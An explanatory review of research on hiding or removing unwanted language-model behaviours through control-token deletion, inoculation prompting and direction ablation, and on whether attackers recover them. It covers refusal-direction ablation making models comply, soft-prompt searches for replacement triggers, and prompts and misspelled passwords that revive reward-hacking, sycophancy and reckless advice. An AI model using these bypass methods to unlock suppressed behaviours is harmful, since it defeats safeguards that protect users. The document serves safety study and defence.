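# Can attackers recover a behaviour after its trigger embedding is deleted or its activation direction is ablated?

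## What does deleting an embedding or ablating a direction change in a model?

Deleting a token embedding and ablating an activation direction are two ways to edit a trained language model so that it stops showing an unwanted behaviour, such as giving reckless medical advice, cheating on coding tests or answering questions about dangerous pathogens in detail. Both edits take little compute and leave most of what the model learned in place. This helps preserve the model's other abilities, but whatever produced the behaviour may also remain. How hard it is for an attacker to recover the behaviour depends on which part of the model the developer edited and which parts the attacker can access.

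### The parts of a language model

A language model computes with vectors, so text has to be converted into vectors first. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary and gives each token its number in that vocabulary. The model uses this number to look up a row in a large table, the embedding table. That row, a vector of a few thousand numbers, is the token's embedding, which the model uses in place of the token.

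The embedding is the starting value of the model's internal state at that position in the text, which researchers also call the residual stream. The state then passes through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the states before it)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

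Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on one position at a time. Each layer adds its output to the state, so the state is the sum of the token's embedding and all layer outputs so far. After the last layer, an output matrix with one row per vocabulary entry turns the state into a score for each possible next token, and the scores are then converted into probabilities. In some models, the output matrix is the same as the embedding table ("tied" embeddings).

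All these tables and matrices hold the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set by training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It can change every weight, but a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources. It leaves each original matrix unchanged and learns an update to add to it. The update is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, and its rank is the width of the thin one. For a square matrix 5,120 numbers on a side, a full update has about 26 million entries, while a LoRA update of rank 32 has about 330,000. Together, these small matrices form an adapter, which developers can store separately from the model or merge into it.

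### Deleting one row

Developers can also add entries to a vocabulary. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two language models, describes new tokens that mark where an assistant's turn or its reasoning starts and stops. Their embedding rows kept their random initial values until a later training stage introduced the chat format that used them.

A control token is an added token whose presence switches a behaviour on or off. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained models on examples of harmful advice labelled with such a token, so that the behaviour became attached to the token, and then served the models without the token's rows. The token has one row in the embedding table and one in the output matrix, or a single shared row if the embeddings are tied. The two rows together take up about 20 kilobytes. The models have 27 to 32 billion parameters,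 so the smallest takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes a parameter.

If an input does not contain the token whose embedding was deleted, the model never looks up the missing row. Every other row and matrix is unchanged, so the internal state is the same as before at every layer. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) rely on the same fact in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, but they add a word instead of deleting one. They train only the new word's embedding and point out that any prompt without the word is guaranteed to get the original model's output.

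Deleting a token's row from the output matrix leaves the token without a score, so the model cannot generate it. *LiteToken* (2026), a proposal for trimming useless tokens from vocabularies, removes tokens from the output this way. The other tokens keep their scores, and their probabilities rise in equal proportion. This rise is negligible unless the model was likely to produce the deleted token.

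Deleting the trigger's embedding row serves only to stop anyone from supplying the token, so it doesn't change the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. If the model gives less reckless advice on those prompts than it otherwise would, the training before the deletion is the reason. Africa and Holmes tested their models with and without the row, and the rates of misaligned answers differed by at most one percentage point: 17% against 18% on a Qwen model, and 18.7% against 19.1% on a Gemma model.

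### Removing access and removing content

A single embedding row can still have a large effect on a model's behaviour. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained one new embedding for each of seven behaviours on a small Gemma model and kept all its other parameters fixed. One new word was trained on examples averaging 1.2 sentences, and putting it in the prompt closed 98% of the gap between that length and the model's default average of 42.9 sentences. The words for flattery and deliberately wrong answers fully closed the gaps for those behaviours. Since no other weights changed, the frozen model must already have been able to flatter and to answer wrongly, and the new embeddings triggered those abilities.

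Deleting an embedding removes access to a behaviour but almost none of its content. The model loses an input that leads to the behaviour and keeps nearly all the parameters that produce it.

The clearest numbers come from a related method. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained models to answer hazardous biology questions when a control token is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The token stays in the model, but the company running the model never writes it. Without the token, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 86.3% of the hazardous questions and answered 10.1% correctly. With the token at the start of its reply, it refused none and answered 80.4% correctly, slightly above the 79.2% scored by the model before this training. The model had kept the knowledge, and access to it depended on one vector. Africa and Holmes did delete an embedding, and the unwanted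 trait returned when they put the row back into the deployed model. They regard this as an advantage in some cases, since a developer may want to keep a dual-use skill, such as knowledge of cyber-attacks, for trusted users.

For contrast, they also ran GRAFT, a method based on gradient routing. During fine-tuning, it sends the updates from flagged harmful examples into a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes before release. This is meant to remove the content itself, so restoring the right input should not help an attacker, because the part of the model that responded to it should be gone. Unlearning, which means training or editing a finished model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, has the same aim. Only an attack can test whether a given method achieves it.

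### Ablating a direction

Directional ablation works on the internal state, further in than the embedding table. Researchers have found that some behaviours vary along a single direction in that state. To find one, Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the internal states for each group at many layers and positions, and subtracted one average from the other. They kept the difference that worked best in tests. Scaled to length one, it gives a unit vector r, and ablation removes from a state x whatever part of it lies along r:

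x' = x − r(r·x)

The product r·x is a number that measures how much of r is in x. If the state had only two entries, x = (3, 4), and r were (1, 0), ablating r would give (0, 4). In a real model the state has thousands of entries, and ablation sets the component along r to zero without changing the rest. Arditi and colleagues apply it at every layer and every position, after each of the two additions, so that no later layer can write the direction back in.

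In their case the direction carried refusal. Ablating it made 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, comply with requests they would have refused, so the attacker was the one doing the ablating. A developer can use the same operation against an unwanted behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) does so for capitulation, where a model abandons a correct answer. The ablation also altered the models' replies to the opening question, before any capitulation could occur, so the comparison had to be limited to questions that the model answered correctly both with and without it. Deleting a token's row has no effect on inputs that lack the token, whereas an ablation can change the output on any input whose state has some component along r, which in practice may be all of them.

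There are two ways to carry out an ablation. At run time, a hook (a piece of code that intercepts the state between one step and the next) does the subtraction while the model works, and the weights stay as they were. Alternatively the developer writes the ablation into the weights. Every matrix W that writes to the state gets the same treatment as the state itself:

W' = W − r(rᵀW)

The edit applies to the embedding table, the output matrices of attention and of the MLPs, the table of position embeddings if the model has one, and any bias terms that write to the state. Arditi and colleagues show that the two versions are equivalent. The state is a sum of what these parts write, so if none of them writes anything along r, the state has no component along r.

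*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses the hook and the weight edit interchangeably but notes that they correspond to different threat models. A hook discards nothing permanently, while the weight edit discards rᵀW, which is one number for each column of each matrix. Nobody can recover these numbers from W' and r alone, because any values would have led to the same W'.

This edit mostly removes access to content rather than the content itself, though the access it blocks is internal to the model. It changes the matrices that write to the state. The matrices inside the layers that read from the state keep all their weights, including any that responded to r, and the weights that compute everything else are also kept.

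### Three kinds of attacker

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers by their access. Two of its types matter here: customers of a fine-tuning service, who upload data and observe the resulting model's output, and people who can read and modify the weights. A third type, the weakest, can only use prompts, and the survey doesn't cover such attacks.

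A text-only attacker can send only typed text. Lee and colleagues design for this case, assuming that the provider controls the tokenizer and the serving software and that the attacker sees only output tokens and their scores. Typing a deleted token's name does not produce the token. When the tokenizer has no entry for Lee and colleagues' control token, it splits the typed string into five ordinary tokens, whose embeddings have no special connection to the deleted one. The attacker cannot switch off an ablation either, because it applies to every prompt, so they can only look for wording that leads to the behaviour by some other route.

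Customers of a fine-tuning service can also change a model's weights indirectly. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service where customers bring their own data, loss function and rewards and run the training through an API. The sample code in the company's December 2025 announcement, *Tinker*, passes a prompt to the model as a list of token numbers. On such a service, hiding a control token from the tokenizer would not be enough, because a customer could still select the token's row in the embedding table by number unless the row had been deleted.

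That customer may be unable to add a new row to the embedding table. Africa and Holmes, for example, fine-tuned with adapters that cover the attention and MLP matrices but not the embedding table. But the customer does not need the row if training can make the model show the behaviour in response to ordinary text. An ablation written into the weights removes a rank-one piece, r(rᵀW), from each matrix, so even the smallest LoRA update can represent the missing piece exactly. Training might restore that piece, find another way to produce the behaviour, or do neither with the data the customer has. If the provider keeps a run-time hook in place, the hook cancels any such restoration, and the behaviour has to rely on other directions.

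An attacker who holds the weights can feed in any vector, edit any matrix and train on any data. How hard it is to recover the behaviour depends heavily on what came with the weights. Someone who also has the deleted row can put it back, as Africa and Holmes acknowledge, and a 20-kilobyte row is easy to leak or leave behind in an old checkpoint. An ablation that exists only as a hook is also easy to undo. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, the ablated and normal models share the same program and weights and differ only in whether the hooks are installed, so an attacker who runs the weights without the hooks has the original model. Neither kind of recovery requires a search, so neither is evidence about how well the behaviour was hidden.

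If the trigger's embedding row has really been deleted, an attacker can search for a substitute. The usual tool is a soft prompt, a short series of input vectors that gradient descent adjusts while the model's weights stay fixed. The vectors need not match any token in the vocabulary. In *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024) place 10 to 50 such vectors before the embeddings of the real text. Their purpose is defensive, to make a model withhold what it has learned, but the technique works towards any output that someone can write down as a target. A trained control token is in effect a named soft prompt one vector long, which is why an attacker can try this method to replace it.

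When a developer ablates a direction by editing the weights, an attacker cannot read the removed values from the weights that remain. The attacker can instead train the model further or look for inputs that produce the behaviour without the direction. If the developer published the model before editing it, the attacker can run that earlier version.

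## How is a behaviour tied to a token that is later deleted?

Deleting a token can block a behaviour only if training has made the behaviour depend on that token. The basic method is to include the token in the training examples that show the behaviour and leave it out of the others. The model then learns to predict the behaviour after the token and something else without it.

### From control codes to inoculation

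The recipe predates chat assistants. Africa and Holmes list among its forerunners CTRL, a 2019 language model that learned control codes, and a 2023 study by Korbak, Shi and colleagues, who tagged pretraining documents as good or bad. Maini, Goyal and colleagues report in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) that such tagging produced less toxic models than fine-tuning did at around 100 million parameters. They also put a harmfulness tag into the pretraining data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. During generation, a search procedure avoids continuations after which the model is likely to output the tag. They report that if the model learns to associate the tag with harmful text only during fine-tuning, later harmless fine-tuning breaks the association.

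Inoculation means training on unwanted behaviour under a label, so that the behaviour is weaker when the label is absent. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) use a system prompt as the label. This is an instruction that the model reads before the user's message, and it asks for the behaviour the developer does not want. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When they instead added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model later answered unrelated questions without the instruction in English, but still often in capitals.

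Their explanation is that a training example changes the weights more when the model predicts it badly. With the instruction in place, the model already predicts Spanish well, so there is little pressure to make Spanish the default. The instruction doesn't help the model predict the capitals, so it still has to learn those from training.

The same technique reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. A single system prompt describing the model as malicious substantially lowered the rate of this misbehaviour across three such datasets.

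In these experiments, a label's effect depends heavily on its meaning. Neither a meaningless string of symbols nor a harmless sentence similar in form to a working prompt inoculated against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that a persona called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on such an association inoculated the model only after it had learned the association. A brand-new token is like an unknown name, so training has to give it a meaning before it can inoculate.

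Riché and Warncke offer a competing account in a 2026 post, which Lee and colleagues summarise. They argue that part of the published effect does not depend on meaning, because a model will attach whatever it learns to any fixed pattern in the training data, including an irrelevant one. If they are right, even an arbitrary token should produce some of the effect.

Africa and Holmes, citing Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, say the company used inoculation prompting in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure against misaligned generalisation in Claude Mythos Preview.

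An English label is insecure because any user can type it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a partial fix, an English label that applies only when a password is present. In a small pilot, the password was a reserved special token whose embedding stayed frozen during fine-tuning. The unwanted trait scored 74.4 with both the label and the token, and at most 17.3 in the conditions without the token. The token with an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt scored only 20.0, so a high score required both the label and the token. The pilot was a single training run, so it is weak evidence of how reliable such a password is.

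### Marking hazardous sentences

Token Inoculation, the method of Lee and colleagues, gives a new token its meaning by marking text. They start from a collection of biology papers that accompanies WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, and first need a way to decide which sentences to mark. With keyword lists they collect 1,000 sentences about laboratory manipulation and 1,000 about clinical medicine. A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a vector. They average the two groups and take the difference, scaled to length one, as a hazard axis:

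a = (μ_lab − μ_clinical) / ‖μ_lab − μ_clinical‖

A sentence's hazard score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and a. The construction resembles the one Arditi and colleagues use for the refusal direction, but here it sorts training data and does not modify the model. The score is crude because it measures wording rather than whether a sentence would help anyone do harm.

Two rounds of training follow:

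1. Continued pretraining on 5,000 of the biology documents and 10,000 general ones. The token stands directly before every biology sentence that scores above 0.15, about 40% of them.
2. Fine-tuning on 2,000 hazardous questions with the token directly before the correct answer, 500 of the same questions without the token and with a refusal as the answer, and 7,089 ordinary examples to preserve general ability.

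In both rounds, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) excludes the positions that hold the token. The model therefore learns to react to the token but is not trained to generate it.

Without the token, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 17.9%. (The 10.1% in the previous section comes from a test in chat format.) This is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options because refusals count as wrong answers. Accuracy on general exams fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on refusals alone reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to 1.9%, but it also reduced general exam accuracy to 47.9% because the model began to refuse harmless biology questions too.

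Results varied across the other models. On Phi-4-14B, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 75.8% to 22.1% with no loss of accuracy on the general exams. On Llama 3.1-8B, it fell only from 71.8% to 30.2%, and general accuracy dropped by almost 16 points. The main model did not cleanly separate hazardous questions from ordinary ones. When the answer options were removed, it refused 87.9% of hazardous questions and also 30.1% of questions from an ordinary virology exam.

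When Lee and colleagues did not mark the sentences and used the token in fine-tuning alone, WMDP-Bio accuracy reached only 36.9%. They also looked at how the token changed the likelihood of words inside the model. After fine-tuning alone, it made refusal words less likely. With marking as well, it also made words from the hazardous domain more likely. This fits Tan and colleagues' claim that a label needs a meaning, although the token had a sizeable effect without one.

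### Describing a quarantine mode

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, give a new token (a neologism) its meaning through documents that describe it. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. Their token names a quarantine mode. They used language models to write hundreds of thousands of short documents in which an AI behaves badly inside this mode, with comments explaining that it behaves normally outside it. The documents covered three topics: risky advice, rogue behaviour and misuse. For variety, they combined 500 behaviours for each topic with 100 kinds of document, such as chat logs and terminal sessions.

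The main model was the 120-billion-parameter base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. It went through three stages:

1. Midtraining on 600 million tokens, half from the synthetic documents and half from old pretraining data.
2. Ordinary assistant training on 200,000 conversations that never mention the token.
3. Fine-tuning on 18,447 conversations that contain risky medical, financial or sports advice. The system prompt places the model in quarantine mode, in one of 64 wordings.

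The loss excludes the token itself, as in Token Inoculation. A version without this mask was markedly less safe, and the team could not explain why.

When the system prompt omitted the token at test time, the model gave harmful advice on 21% of new questions of the same kind, compared with 49% for a baseline without the special midtraining. Averaged over six tests of broader misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Plain inoculation prompting, which uses an English label and no special midtraining, did better on the advice questions and about as well on the broader tests. It also carried over harmless habits from the training data, such as answering in verse, at least as well. For this model in ordinary use, midtraining on 300 million tokens of invented documents therefore had no advantage over a sentence of English.

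The recipe's results also varied with model size and the amount of synthetic data. It did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model of the same family, and on a 550-billion-parameter one it helped with broad misbehaviour but not noticeably with risky advice. In a separate series of runs at 120 billion parameters, 300 million tokens of synthetic data worked best, and six times as much raised the rate of harmful advice from 26% to 38%. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that with enough documents, the described misbehaviour has more influence on the model than the condition attached to it.

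The dispute about meaning can be partly assessed using control models whose documents described a harmless mode, such as one in which the AI relates every question to baking. These documents still lowered broad misbehaviour by 13 points on average, compared with 20 for the documents about unsafe behaviour. They lowered risky advice by 9 points, compared with 31.5. Riché and Warncke seem to be right about a good part of the broad effect, and Tan and colleagues about most of the narrower effect on risky advice.

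The team also tried reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and a judge rewards the dangerous ones. Midtraining on all three unsafe topics kept misbehaviour near zero outside the mode in every run, while plain inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the reward also covered following formatting instructions, plain inoculation prompting did better than midtraining. Some models, which could not write the token, announced made-up modes before giving bad advice, so the team had to change the judge's instructions to give such answers no reward.

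### Training two rows on a frozen model

In neologism inoculation prompting (NIP), Africa and Holmes give the token its meaning by training only its two rows, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Both rows start as copies of the rows for "thing", a word unrelated to the behaviours in question.

The training data are about 1,000 matched pairs. Each pair has a request x, an answer y⁺ that shows the unwanted trait and an answer y⁻ to the same request that does not. Because the topic is the same on both sides, the trait should be the main difference between them. From the pairs they build six forms of question:

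| Form | What the model reads | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | An answer and a request to name its distinctive behaviour | The token for y⁺, an ordinary word for y⁻ |
| Recognition | An answer and the question whether it contains what the token stands for | Yes or no |
| Comparison | Two answers and the question which contains more of it | A or B |
| Counterfactual | y⁺ and three possible changes to it | The change that would remove the trait |
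| Description | An answer and a request to describe its behaviour in one sentence | For y⁺, a sentence that uses the token |
| Directive | A request for an answer of the token's kind | y⁺ itself |

If e is the new embedding row and u the new output row, training minimises

L(e, u) = −E[log p(a | q)] + λ · [max(0, ‖e‖ − m)² + max(0, ‖u‖ − m)²]

The first term is the ordinary language-model loss, where E is the average over all pairs of a question q and its correct reply a. It shrinks as the model gives the correct replies higher probability. The second term is a penalty on length, where ‖e‖ is the length (norm) of the row, m is the median length of the rows in the embedding table and λ is 0.1. A row shorter than m is not penalised. If m were 1 and the row had length 1.5, the penalty would be 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025. The penalty keeps the new token about as long as ordinary ones, which makes comparisons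 with them fair. It has little effect on the token's meaning, since dropping it in pilot runs on smaller models barely changed how well the model recognised the trait. The question forms mattered far more. Training on directives alone, the method of earlier work on neologisms, failed in 11 of 12 pilot settings.

The inoculation step then freezes the token's two rows and trains a rank-32 LoRA adapter on 5,000 examples. In half of them, the system prompt is only the token, and the answer shows both the unwanted trait and a wanted one. For the advice tasks, the wanted trait is at least a sentence of historical background. The other half show only the wanted trait, under neutral prompts, unrelated prompts or prompts that negate the label. This half repeats 500 distinct clean examples, which come from stratified inoculation prompting, the method of *Don't Inoculate Everything*. The last step is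 to serve the model without the token's rows.

Africa and Holmes ran this three times on each of Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. They use "leakage" to mean the unwanted trait that remains without the label, and average it over six kinds of system prompt that do not ask for the trait. The table gives leakage on a scale from 0 to 100, in the order Qwen / Gemma / OLMo. The middle column shows results for stratified inoculation prompting with an English label.

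| Unwanted trait | No inoculation | English label | NIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous sports advice | 88.7 / 76.9 / 42.5 | 13.7 / 12.4 / 24.4 | 11.9 / 12.0 / 21.6 |
| Gaming a stated metric | 78.4 / 80.7 / 44.2 | 16.9 / 17.7 / 31.3 | 15.4 / 15.3 / 18.6 |
| Hard-coding test answers | 96.3 / 98.5 / 87.1 | 4.9 / 5.3 / 5.7 | 4.4 / 5.4 / 5.6 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | 29.8 / – / 14.9 | 17.7 / – / 14.7 | 27.4 / – / 18.1 |
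| Harassment | 24.7 / 22.8 / 8.8 | 18.2 / 19.5 / 20.3 | 20.2 / 20.2 / 19.7 |

In the first three rows, NIP and the English label both remove most of the trait. NIP's small lead on sports advice disappears once the English label gets the same clean examples. The case for the token therefore depends on whether users can bring the behaviour back by typing, which the next section covers. The choice of token can also matter. On the hard-coding task, four tokens trained the same way on Qwen leaked between 4% and 14%, and there was no reliable way to predict which would do well.

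Retention, the share of answers that keep the wanted trait, was high on two of the models. On sports, NIP kept the historical background in 98.5% of Qwen's answers and 89.2% of Gemma's, compared with 19.3% and 14.3% for plain inoculation prompting without clean examples. With NIP, OLMo kept the trait in only 26.5% of finance answers and 14.8% of medical ones, while with the English label it kept the trait in about half. Part of the wanted behaviour had apparently become tied to the token along with the unwanted behaviour. With the token present, words that open a historical account, such as "originated" and "began", became more likely inside OLMo.

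The last two rows of the table are failures. In the sycophancy task, the model learns to confirm whatever answer the user proposes. NIP hardly reduced this on Qwen and left OLMo slightly worse than no inoculation. The token's meaning was well trained, with 90% accuracy on held-out questions, so poor training was not the cause. The model had learned the trait without tying it to the token, and a token only helps with the part of a trait that it absorbs. On sports and finance, Africa and Holmes measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the model's internal state towards recklessness when there was no prompt. The methods that shifted it further also tended to leak more.

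The English label also did poorly on harassment. Both methods reduced the score only modestly on Qwen and Gemma, and more than doubled it on OLMo. The token's meaning may well have been the problem here. The matched pairs contrasted a toxic reply with a polite rewrite, so the two replies differed in tone and register as well as hostility, and the models were poor at naming the trait.

### Putting the token back

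If a model rarely gives bad answers without the token, training may have destroyed the behaviour or made it depend on the token. Restoring the token and checking whether the bad answers return distinguishes these cases.

In Token Inoculation, supplying the token restored accuracy on hazardous questions for Llama 3.1-8B (70.7%, against 69.8% originally), as it had for Qwen2.5-14B, and nearly did so for Phi-4-14B (72.9%, against 75.8%). Lee and colleagues also gave a further round of refusal training to a Qwen model that writes out its answers. It then answered 1.3% of the hazardous questions correctly without the token and 43.6% with it, which is about what the original model scores in that format. A model given only refusal training scored 0.5% with the token. This does not show that the model had lost the knowledge, because it had never been trained to respond to the token.

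When the quarantine token was put back in the system prompt, O'Brien and colleagues' models misbehaved about as much as a model that had skipped midtraining and was given the same prompt. The control models, whose documents were about baking or another harmless mode, also misbehaved about as much. All of these models had the same fine-tuning on risky advice under the token, and this fine-tuning seems to have tied the behaviour to the token more than the documents did.

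Of the three methods, only NIP deletes the token's rows, so its restoration test is the most direct. When Africa and Holmes put the row back and used the token as the system prompt, the danger of the advice, scored from 0 to 1, rose to between 0.52 and 0.55 above that of the base model (the model before any fine-tuning).

A second measurement looks at the model's preferences instead of its answers. For a request with one reckless and one safe answer, the margin is

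M = log p(reckless answer) − log p(safe answer)

The margin is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A rise of one nat multiplies the odds of the reckless answer over the safe one by e, about 2.7. Africa and Holmes averaged the margin over 100 pairs for each of two tasks, sports and finance. With no prompt, the inoculated models favoured the reckless answer 12 to 75 nats less than the base models did. The token raised the margin by 32 to 72 nats, and even 32 nats multiplies the odds by about 80 trillion. The numbers are this large because log-probabilities add up over every token of an answer, so a difference of half a nat per token comes to 50 nats over 100 tokens.

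In the same measurement on the frozen base model, with the new rows attached but before any harmful fine-tuning, the token raised the margin by only 0.6 to 1.6 nats on Qwen and not at all on Gemma, while the English label raised it by 4 to 14 nats. On OLMo, the token had no more effect than any other one-word prompt. The two rows alone produce little recklessness. The strong response to them comes from the adapter, which stays in the model after the developer deletes the rows.

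## Can a user bring the behaviour back by typing text?

Because the adapter stays in the deployed model, a text-only attacker could replace the deleted token with any typed input that affects the adapter in a similar way. Such inputs are easy to find if the label is an English sentence. With NIP's deleted token, hand-written prompts mostly failed to recover the behaviour on sports and finance advice, but a gradient search found typed prompts that recovered it on two of three models.

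### English labels and prompts that resemble them

When the label is in English, other prompts can also bring the behaviour back, including some that ask for the opposite. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) use the title's term for a model that behaves well on standard safety questions but badly when the prompt shares some feature with the data that taught it to misbehave.

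In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on insecure code under a system prompt that called the model malicious, then asked eight open questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers under system prompts that only asked for honesty or truth-seeking, and especially often under one that told it not to worry about giving offence. These milder prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version fine-tuned on secure code, so the sensitivity came from the fine-tuning on insecure code.

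They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against a hidden persona. The training data mixed about 3,000 harmless examples with 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, all to questions with an unusual formatting instruction. The inoculation prompt was an instruction to take on an unexpected character when role-playing. Inoculation worked in nine of ten training runs. Given the formatting instruction and no system prompt, those nine models almost never gave their name as Hitler, compared with 31% of the time without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt, they nearly always did. A prompt that forbade unexpected characters also revived the persona. So did one that asked for funny role-play, though the rate varied from 0% in some models to 90% in others. But when models were trained with a different inoculation prompt, only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

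A likely reason is that plain inoculation puts the label on every training example. No example pairs a similar-looking prompt with normal behaviour, so the model can respond to the label's form or a few of its words, as well as its meaning.

The problem also occurs without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on ordinary chat data mixed with insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. In another test, they trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. This reduced the rate under the Python prompt to 0.41%, which is very low but still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

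Training a model on its own outputs instead of another model's helped two of three models. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong trivia answers under a label. When the test prompt repeated the label exactly, about 12% of its answers to the eight open questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, and 22% if it had trained on another model's. Once it had trained on its own answers, a harmless variant of the label and an opposite label had no effect. In a similar test with a longer label, training on its own outputs helped a DeepSeek model substantially but did not help a Qwen model.

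### Clean examples and passwords

Stratified inoculation prompting, the method of *Don't Inoculate Everything*, adds the missing contrast. It repeats a small set of clean examples, which show only the wanted trait, until they make up a quarter of the training run. As in NIP, these examples come with prompts other than the label, including negations of it, while all the remaining examples keep the label. In six combinations of model and trait, the method left less of the unwanted trait than plain inoculation did under prompts that don't request it. When 5% of the supposedly clean examples showed the unwanted trait, average leakage rose from 22.4 to 29.7 on a 100-point scale, and it reached 58.9 when half of them did.

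After this training, a user can still bring out the trait by typing the label. Replacing half of the bad answers under the label with clean ones reduced the trait by roughly half when the label was present.

In the main tests of the password lock, the label applies only when a rare string, the password, is present. Some clean examples carry the same label with a wrong password or none. The provider can strip the real password from users' messages. In all six set-ups of *Don't Inoculate Everything*, the correct password brought out more of the trait than any of nine wrong passwords or three altered spellings. For dangerous sports advice, the score was about 88 with the password and at most 30 with an alternative. The gap was narrowest for sycophancy, where the password scored 75 and the highest-scoring alternative, the password in square brackets, scored 40. The password could also bring out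 the trait without the label. For medical advice, it scored 55 with an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt.

Africa and Holmes tested the same password lock on their three models and found it easier to bypass. On the same 0-to-1 danger scale, altered spellings and wrong passwords raised scores to 0.14 to 0.55 above the base model's. A filter that standardises spelling before checking for the password would catch the bracketed version, but near-spellings still got through on Qwen, as did almost any variant on Gemma. On OLMo, the label's password clause brought the behaviour back even with no password in it.

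Both teams used nearly the same training mixture, so the difference probably comes from the models. Before relying on a lock, a provider would have to test it on its own model.

### Typing a token's name

O'Brien and colleagues' quarantine token shows that a special token doesn't solve the problem if the training prompts also contain English. At test time they used the plain system prompt "You are an AI assistant" and three versions that added a mode in ordinary words, all without the token.

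| Mode named in the prompt | Harmful advice | Broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

Two English words were enough to undo the inoculation against harmful advice, since the baseline without the special midtraining gave such advice 49% of the time. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts produced the same near-zero rates of harmful advice, so the model didn't learn to misbehave in quarantine mode from the midtraining documents alone.

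The fine-tuning prompts placed the token inside sentences about an AI assistant in some mode or environment, and the test prompts reused that wording. The models seem to have associated the behaviour partly with the wording. Similarly, the models trained by reinforcement learning often still misbehaved when the token was replaced with English synonyms or the sentence containing it was negated, although the effect varied widely between runs.

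Africa and Holmes saw the same thing when they combined their own token with English. After they added a short sentence containing the token to an English label, Gemma still gave misaligned answers 28% of the time when a user typed the label, because the trait stayed attached to the English part. This is why NIP uses the token alone as the system prompt.

In Token Inoculation, typing the token's name has the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues tested one case where the tokenizer converts the name in the user's message into the real token, and another where it has no entry for the name and splits it into ordinary pieces. The table shows refusal rates in percent for Qwen2.5-14B / Llama 3.1-8B / Phi-4-14B, in that order.

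| User's message | Hazardous questions | Ordinary virology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Without the token's name | 86.3 / 78.1 / 85.0 | 25.3 / 24.7 / 15.7 |
| Name becomes the real token | 88.8 / 99.9 / 94.9 | 38.0 / 100 / 45.2 |
| Name splits into pieces | 97.3 / 100 / 90.3 | 77.7 / 100 / 26.5 |

Even the real token does not unlock the answers when a user puts it in a question. In fine-tuning, it always came directly before the answer, in the assistant's turn, where a user's message cannot place it. During pretraining, the token marked hazardous sentences, so adding it to a question may make the question look more hazardous. That would not explain why the split name, which the model never saw in training, raised refusals even further on Qwen.

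A user who types the token's name mostly gets refusals instead of useful answers. With the real token in the question, Llama refused 99.2% of general questions outside science, up from 0.5%. These tests cover only the token's name, so they are weak evidence of whether other wording would avoid the refusals.

### Twenty-one prompts against a deleted token

Africa and Holmes test NIP with a wider range of text. Their trigger rate is the share of misaligned answers to the eight open questions when the system prompt is the English label, one of two paraphrases or one of two versions with a single word changed. NIP never trained on the English label, so this tests whether the label triggers misaligned answers anyway. The rates are percentages, in the order Qwen / Gemma / OLMo.

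| Task | Stratified inoculation | NIP |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 32.1 / 19.5 / 12.2 | 0.1 / 5.6 / 1.0 |
| Finance | 32.3 / 26.5 / 2.7 | 0.4 / 3.5 / 0.2 |
| Medical | 22.4 / 14.9 / 3.2 | 6.5 / 7.6 / 0.7 |
| Unpopular taste in art | 5.7 / 2.7 / 1.8 | 5.5 / 2.7 / 0.2 |

The last row is weak evidence about Qwen and Gemma because its label is a harmless request for unpopular opinions. Under a request of this kind, the base models already gave answers that the judge called misaligned 19.2% of the time for Qwen and 17.0% for Gemma.

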